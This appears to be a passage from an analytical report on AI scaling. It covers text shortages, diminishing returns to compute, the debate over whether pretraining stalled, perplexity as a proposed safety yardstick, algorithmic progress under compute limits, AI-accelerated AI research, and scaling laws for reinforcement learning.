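A shortage of text matters most if compute keeps growing quickly. In Nesov's scenario where budgets stay flat, compute grows 1.4-fold a year and the number of tokens needed grows only 1.18-fold. The same improvements in rewriting and training would then meet the demand for tokens for about 13 years instead of three, so an investment collapse would make the shortage much less urgent.

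The shortage would also affect some subjects more than others. Rewriting helped most in mathematics and code, where models can also learn from verifiers, programs that check their answers. Human text is harder to replace when it covers rare events or practical skills that few people write down, or when it is in a language with few speakers.

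## Diminishing returns from each unit of compute

Even a developer with plenty of text gets less from each unit of compute than from the one before. The scaling law predicts this at every scale, and a plateau would depart from the law, so diminishing returns alone are not a sign that progress is about to stop.

### What a power law implies

The reducible loss is the part above E, the loss of a perfect predictor. In a balanced run with the constants used earlier, it shrinks with training compute C like this:

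reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.1765)

Reducible loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.1765. That is half of 0.353 because parameters and tokens each grow only as the square root of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1765), or about 0.67, which removes about a third of what is left.

Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute, and halving it again means multiplying compute by about 50 again. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the reducible loss halves about every 2.7 years. If a developer instead added the same amount of compute every year, the second halving would take about 50 times as long as the first.

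The table starts from Chinchilla and compares this normal pattern with a true plateau, which appears when the amount of text stays fixed and all extra compute goes into a larger model.

| Compute | Reducible loss, ample text | Fall | Reducible loss, fixed text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.155 | – | 0.155 | – |
| 10 times | 0.103 | 33% | 0.112 | 28% |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 33% | 0.092 | 17% |
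| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 33% | 0.084 | 9% |
| 10,000 times | 0.031 | 33% | 0.080 | 5% |

With ample text, the absolute gains get smaller, from 0.052 in the first step to 0.015 in the last. The curve therefore seems to level off on ordinary axes, although the same numbers make a straight line on logarithmic axes. With fixed text, the line bends on both kinds of axes, because each step removes a smaller fraction than the one before.

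Telling the two apart requires a good estimate of E. If researchers set E 0.05 too low, the steady 33% falls would appear to be 25% at the first step and shrink to 16% by the fourth. That would look like the start of a plateau, even though the power law still holds.

### Why measures of progress disagree

Loss is an average over single tokens, but a user cares whether the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong finishes the task 37% of the time. At 0.5% it finishes 61% of the time, and at 0.1% it finishes 90% of the time. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task the model finishes half the time, from 69 steps to 138, and every further halving doubles it again. Smaller and smaller improvements in accuracy can therefore produce exponential growth in task length. In practice the relationship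 is looser, because agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They barely move while the questions are too hard, climb quickly once the model can answer about half of them, and flatten near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces this effect by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

Measured progress still depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI checked four measures for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It found one in every measure except an index built from a test called WeirdML, where progress continued at its old pace. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions.

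Benchmarks may also overstate how useful AI is at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier. Some of the gap may come from converting index scores into task lengths, but even a gap a third as large would matter to an investor who forecasts revenue from benchmarks.

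### The claim that pretraining had stalled

Pretraining is the text-prediction stage that the scaling law describes. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Around the same time, journalists reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved less than the company hoped. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

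*GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model, calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". The model cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, or 15 and 10 times as much as GPT-4o, and the notes conclude that it wasn't good enough to justify the expense. That conclusion is about whether the model was worth its price, so it doesn't show whether the scaling law had failed.

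In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a comparison that helps to separate the two. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so more pretraining still helped. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI had found a better way to spend its money than on more pretraining.

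According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

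Diminishing returns don't easily explain why the flat stretch ended so abruptly. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

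Anthropic's results support gw's account. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR observed Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A general limit on pretraining should have affected both companies.

The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this change. The test set comes from OpenAI's codebase, so a model trained on a larger share of code could do better on it without improving as much on other subjects.

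In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining was still improving but getting less attention than reinforcement learning. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flat stretch came from poor returns and how much from adding too little compute.

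### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI released the losses as part of a proposal by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for the correct token. GPT-4's 0.91 corresponds to 40%.

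Under the proposal, each developer would promise not to cross an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they didn't say where to set the first limit or who would check compliance.

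A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, which is that it accounts for more efficient training methods. If a developer finds a method that needs half as much compute, it can train a better model without using more compute, and the improvement will still show up in the model's loss.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. A developer could also shift its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests the model. A cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

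Events since 2024 support Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was hardly moving in April 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster that month. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own capability index. The loss alone would have suggested a stall in 2024 and a sudden acceleration in 2026, neither of which appeared in ECI.

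METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as reasoning tokens. If so, benchmark scores can rise while the loss stays flat. This is a hypothesis from a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

Another possibility is that the industry-wide index hides separate changes at each company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the growth rate of OpenAI's ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the later change is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

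Comparing companies by loss is difficult because each one tests on its own code. Only the slopes are comparable, and even those depend on what is in the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They couldn't fairly compare losses across models trained on different data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. Loss can therefore change over time because the data improved, even if the returns to compute stayed the same.

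### When the next run is not worth its cost

A developer can stop scaling while the power law still holds. If every tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the last one, it also has to earn about ten times as much extra revenue, although it reduces the loss by only two-thirds as much. The returns can then be positive but too small to pay for the run. Investors who fear this may withdraw their money before any plateau appears.

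The cost of running the model also matters. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, but customers paid 10 to 15 times as much per request. A developer can keep some of the benefit by training a smaller model to imitate the large one, but still has to pay for the large model's training run.

This kind of stall tends to be temporary, because the price of a given result keeps falling. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, the cost of the same effective compute falls 3.9-fold each year. A run that would cost $10 billion today would cost $1 billion in about 20 months. If algorithmic progress stopped, that drop would take nearly seven years.

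A small fall in loss can also matter far more than its size suggests. According to Pachocki's post, a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. It typically gave the correct token a probability of 47%, compared with 40% for GPT-4. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the 2026 rate, or roughly three to four years at the earlier rate.

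However, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about the chart, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The newer models also had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, so the lower loss can't fully explain their mathematical ability. Linking a loss of 0.70 to any particular ability is a guess, and the ability could appear at a higher or lower loss.

Commercial value is a poor guide to dangerous abilities. A company needs many customers to recover the cost of a training run, while an attacker may need a model to succeed only once. A government might also pay for a model that finds weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, even if no company could profit from it. Weak commercial returns would therefore delay such abilities only as long as no government or other buyer would pay for the training run.

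### What evidence would reveal a plateau

The best evidence of this kind of stall would be a chart of loss against training compute for models trained in similar ways and tested on several kinds of unseen text. The curve would be bending if each tenfold increase in compute removed a clearly smaller fraction of the reducible loss than the one before, provided the estimate of the irreducible loss, E, was sound. One disappointing model would not be enough, because a large training run can fail through software faults or badly chosen settings.

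The pattern would also have to appear at more than one company, after each had actually increased its compute. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for almost three years and then fell quickly within months, so even a long pause at one company is weak evidence.

AI could keep improving even if pretraining plateaued. For AI as a whole to plateau, capability indexes and performance in real work would also have to level off despite continued reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The tests would need to include tasks that the best models still fail, because scores near 100% flatten even if ability keeps improving. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

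## Whether better algorithms can replace growing compute

If compute stopped growing, developers would still have researchers to improve their algorithms. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a half to two-thirds each year, so AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips if those gains continued. Whether they would continue depends on how much they relied on growing compute.

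### What an algorithm is worth

Researchers call the algorithmic efficiency gained from a new method its compute-equivalent gain. A method that matches the performance of a 10^24 FLOP run with 10^23 FLOP has a gain of ten at that scale.

Most estimates of the combined gain lie between twofold and fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites threefold for pretraining. It also notes that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that include reinforcement learning and other later training are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons, with a 95% range of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates tenfold.

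All of these are averages from a period when compute was growing quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested whether the gains are as large for a developer with little compute. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the standard design before 2017. Removing later improvements from a small transformer one at a time showed that most gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

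In training runs at a range of sizes, however, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a gap of about 350-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing model size against training text added another 3.7-fold gain over the earlier rule, which favoured larger models. The 88% figure refers to these two changes, out of a total gain of 3,360-fold. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips.

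By the study's estimate, training ever larger versions of one modern design would raise its efficiency relative to the LSTM by 63% a year, even if nobody improved the design. If compute stopped growing, an advantage like the transformer's would stay at the size it had already reached. Measured progress can therefore continue for years without any invention and then end when compute stops growing.

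The 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Few people have tried to make LSTMs work well at large scale, so the true gap could be smaller. The study also leaves out gains from better training data and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI has estimated that the gain from reasoning models is equivalent to a further tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

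### Finding new methods with limited compute

Inventing a method often takes very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in each original paper's experiments. Nine needed almost none, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 if a regulator had limited them to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow innovation sharply.

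This does not necessarily contradict the previous study, because researchers can discover a method with little compute even if its full benefit appears only with much more. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, but the transformer's 350-fold advantage appears only at more than 300 times that much compute. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 5% or 95% of the compute.

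Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the earlier work that an innovation built on, so the real compute requirements were higher. But researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully. A compute wall would also be much milder than the caps in the study, since the largest developers would keep hundreds of thousands of chips.

Over time, though, a fixed budget would support less research. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the same budget would support about 60% fewer such projects each year than the year before. Methods that work best at large scale can also look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers could overlook an advance as important as the transformer.

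Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that get more out of the compute they already have, as university groups do now. While compute was growing quickly, developers had good reason to prefer methods that did best on the biggest runs. Algorithmic progress may therefore slow less than its past dependence on scale suggests, though nobody has yet seen a frontier developer shift its research this way.

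### A model in which research depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues work out what would happen if experiments were the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. Their model begins with two equations:

H = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

H is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and X is experimental compute. In the first equation, the horizon is some function F of effective compute, A × C. The second gives the speed at which algorithms improve, which rises with experimental compute by an amount that depends on λ. If β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last.

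Now write g for the yearly growth rate of each quantity, measured as a logarithm. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by s%, the first equation gives:

g(H) = s × [g(A) + g(C)]

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g(A) is proportional to X^λ ÷ A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, g(A) settles at a constant rate. The top and bottom of that fraction must then grow equally fast, so λ × g(X) = β × g(A), which means:

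g(A) = (λ/β) × g(X)

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, putting this into the equation for the horizon gives:

g(H) = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that s was constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.454 for s and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, if compute grows 3.55-fold a year, as in Nesov's trend for the largest training systems, the horizon doubles every 7.4 months, close to the seven months METR had measured.

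In Nesov's scenario with flat budgets, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. The doubling time would lengthen by a factor of about 3.8 (ln 3.55 ÷ ln 1.4), so a seven-month doubling time would become 26 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. The horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, flattening slightly at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across all the language models and tests. Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence consistent with the model but not decisive.

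They then applied the model to OpenAI's compute plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress they need falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon, for example, would be seven years late instead of two.

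### What the faster trend of 2026 means for the model

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon would reach one working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, more than a year before the date Whitfill and colleagues project if compute growth does not slow.

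With its original constants, the model could explain a 3.6-month doubling only if compute were growing about twelvefold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, which means compute grew less than sixfold even with better chips. Something else must have sped up progress, so the forecast dates are outdated. Reinforcement learning is one likely cause of the speedup.

The link between compute and progress could still hold with a larger constant, in which case a compute slowdown would start from a faster pace:

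| Assumption | Doubling time, compute growing 3.55-fold | Doubling time, compute growing 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 2019–2025 | 7 months | 26 months |
| Same trend, research staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 7 months | 19 months |
| Trend of late 2026 | 3.6 months | 14 months |

The second row drops the assumption that only compute limits research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues also count labour, using an estimate that it accounts for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI, where staff numbers grew 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Applying the same formula to the larger fall in compute growth, from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold, lengthens the doubling time 2.6-fold instead of 3.8-fold.

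Which row is the better guide depends on the cause of the stall. In an investment collapse, developers would probably hire fewer people as well as buy fewer chips, so the first row fits better. At a compute wall, they would still have money for researchers. But research labour would have to grow about elevenfold a year to cancel out the slowdown completely. No company can hire people that quickly, though it might be able to add AI researchers at that rate.

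### AI researchers on fixed hardware

If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, better algorithms will make them better at finding further improvements, which could speed up progress without any new chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the strongest objection, that researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need chips.

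Forethought, a research organisation, describes the objection with a formula that economists use for workers and machines:

speed = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, both set to 1 today, and ρ measures how well one can substitute for the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1, software progress can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's speed. For ρ = −0.2 that limit is 2^5, so even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only 32-fold.

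The table applies the formula to smaller amounts of research labour too:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times the speed | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ, mostly from other industries, range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used −0.4, a figure for American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only acceleration would soon stall. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to machines changed perhaps twofold, while AI could increase research labour many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would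 be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best.

Forethought's most important reply is that research needs experiments more than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. But the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, so those chips can run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, and this has not slowed algorithmic progress.

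The finding that the biggest past gains depended on scale strengthens the sceptic's answer. Better algorithms let developers run more small experiments, but these can still miss a method that only helps in a very large run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency exceeds compute, further algorithmic improvements add nothing to capability until the developer gets more compute.

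Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion despite limited compute at 10–40%. It defines one as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute in under a year without new hardware. The wide range is reasonable because nobody has measured ρ for AI research. Even a much smaller acceleration would offset a good deal of lost compute growth.

### How strong the feedback has been

Cunningham and colleagues work out when such an acceleration would sustain itself. With no growth in staff or chips, progress keeps speeding up only if:

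return to research × research gain per point of capability × points gained from efficiency > 1

They set the first term to about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when effective compute rises 2.7-fold. The middle term must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

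Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have needed to make researchers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high, but they expect the benefit per point to be rising.

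Another result, from a METR test, suggests that AI agents run out of research ideas sooner than people do. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making progress at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

Two months later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and studying the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and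 including models from every developer gave 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgements.

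Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when progress is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has, and calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

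That calculation would be much weaker at a compute wall. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed while its compute was growing quickly, so AI labour and experiments increased together. A doubling is also too small to show how much compute limits research. For every value of ρ in the table, ten times the labour makes progress 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast, and the results differ clearly only with far more labour.

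### Getting more from each experiment

A more direct way to get around a shortage of chips is to choose experiments better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and the same limit on chip time.

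Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, that is equivalent to getting two and a half years of chip improvements at once, though only for experiments. Efficiency relative to the experts doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and every three months after that.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, making experiments more efficient has the same effect as adding experimental compute. With chips improving only 1.4-fold a year, experiments would have to become almost seven times as efficient each year for the horizon to keep doubling every seven months, as it did before. If their efficiency doubled every three months, it would rise 16-fold a year, which would be more than enough.

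There are good reasons to doubt that frontier research would gain as much. The three-month trend covers less than a year, and all the problems were small and had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate didn't increase. The models were quickly getting better at reaching a given result with less compute, but were improving more slowly at surpassing it.

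Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts invented nothing new either, so this is weak evidence about whether people are more original. But neither result would be encouraging if a compute wall made developers depend on a successor to the transformer.

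AI systems that do research also need chips to run. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 went to experiments and most of the rest to running the AI models. The experts cost far more, at $9,123 per attempt, but at a compute wall a developer would have to take chips from experiments, training or customers to run these systems. OpenAI was already giving such systems a larger share of its research compute. It reported in July 2026 that the part used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

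A compute wall would therefore probably slow AI by less than the 3.8-fold slowdown in the simplest model, because AI labour and better-chosen experiments can make up for some of the missing chips. Making up for all of them for several years would require either new methods that work well without larger training runs or gains in experimental efficiency that carry over from one chip to hundreds of thousands.

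## Reinforcement learning as a way past the shortage of data

A developer that has plenty of chips but too little text can train its model on the model's own attempts at tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a task many times, and a verifier checks which attempts succeeded. This training probably explains much of why OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning can replace the missing text only if it keeps working as developers use more compute, and if it teaches models things they didn't learn in pretraining.

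### One training cycle

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. Each training step takes 48 maths problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each one. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. The verifier gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the model's usual result on that problem:

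advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all 16 attempts

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The slightly changed model then tries the next 48 problems.

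In reinforcement learning, nobody has to write out the reasoning. The model also produces new attempts each time it returns to a problem, so Khatri and colleagues could train for a long time on about 53,000 problems. But each attempt gets only one score, even if it is 14,000 tokens long, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. Reinforcement learning therefore needs less text but a lot of compute, so it helps much more when data runs short than when compute does.

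Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has only a 1.6% chance. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, so developers have to keep finding harder ones as it improves.

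Each task also needs a verifier. A program can easily check a numerical answer, run tests on code or confirm that a cyberattack worked, but it can't easily judge a business plan. Practice on checkable tasks might still improve a model's other work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the models Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tasks in other subjects one got better while the other got worse.

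### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that results follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as training compute grows:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of unseen test problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, the share it would solve with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

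With B equal to 1, for example, a model achieves 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 percentage points. However, the law describes one model training on one set of problems. A developer close to the ceiling can switch to harder problems or a larger model.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Khatri and colleagues compared methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then ran ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000. These tests extend to only two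 to three times the compute used to fit the curves, so they are weak evidence about a run a hundred times larger.

Some choices raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model approach it faster. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. It helped because the software that writes the attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this mismatch disrupts training. A larger model and a better formula for turning advantages into parameter changes also raised the ceiling. Choices that mostly affected speed included changing the order of the problems, penalising long answers, and letting some chips write attempts continuously while others updated the model.

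A plateau in reinforcement learning can come from a software detail rather than a limit on what the model can learn. Small tests can also mislead developers, because some methods that did best with little compute levelled off at lower performance than others.

Other kinds of task may be less predictable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video games and successfully predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute. But in one game, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and they argue that scaling laws won't exist for every task. Their agents were not language models, so the result may not apply directly to chatbots.

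Part of the recent growth in reinforcement learning was also a one-time gain. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A developer starting from DeepSeek's ratio could increase its reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it matched the compute used for pretraining. After that, reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing much faster than the developer's total compute. The same compute could also go to longer reasoning when people use the model, and the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how the two uses trade off.

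### How pretraining affects the ceiling

If the ceiling depends on pretraining, a shortage of text would hold back reinforcement learning too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control everything the model had seen. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. The models then practised on chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct. The results fit this law:

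R = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

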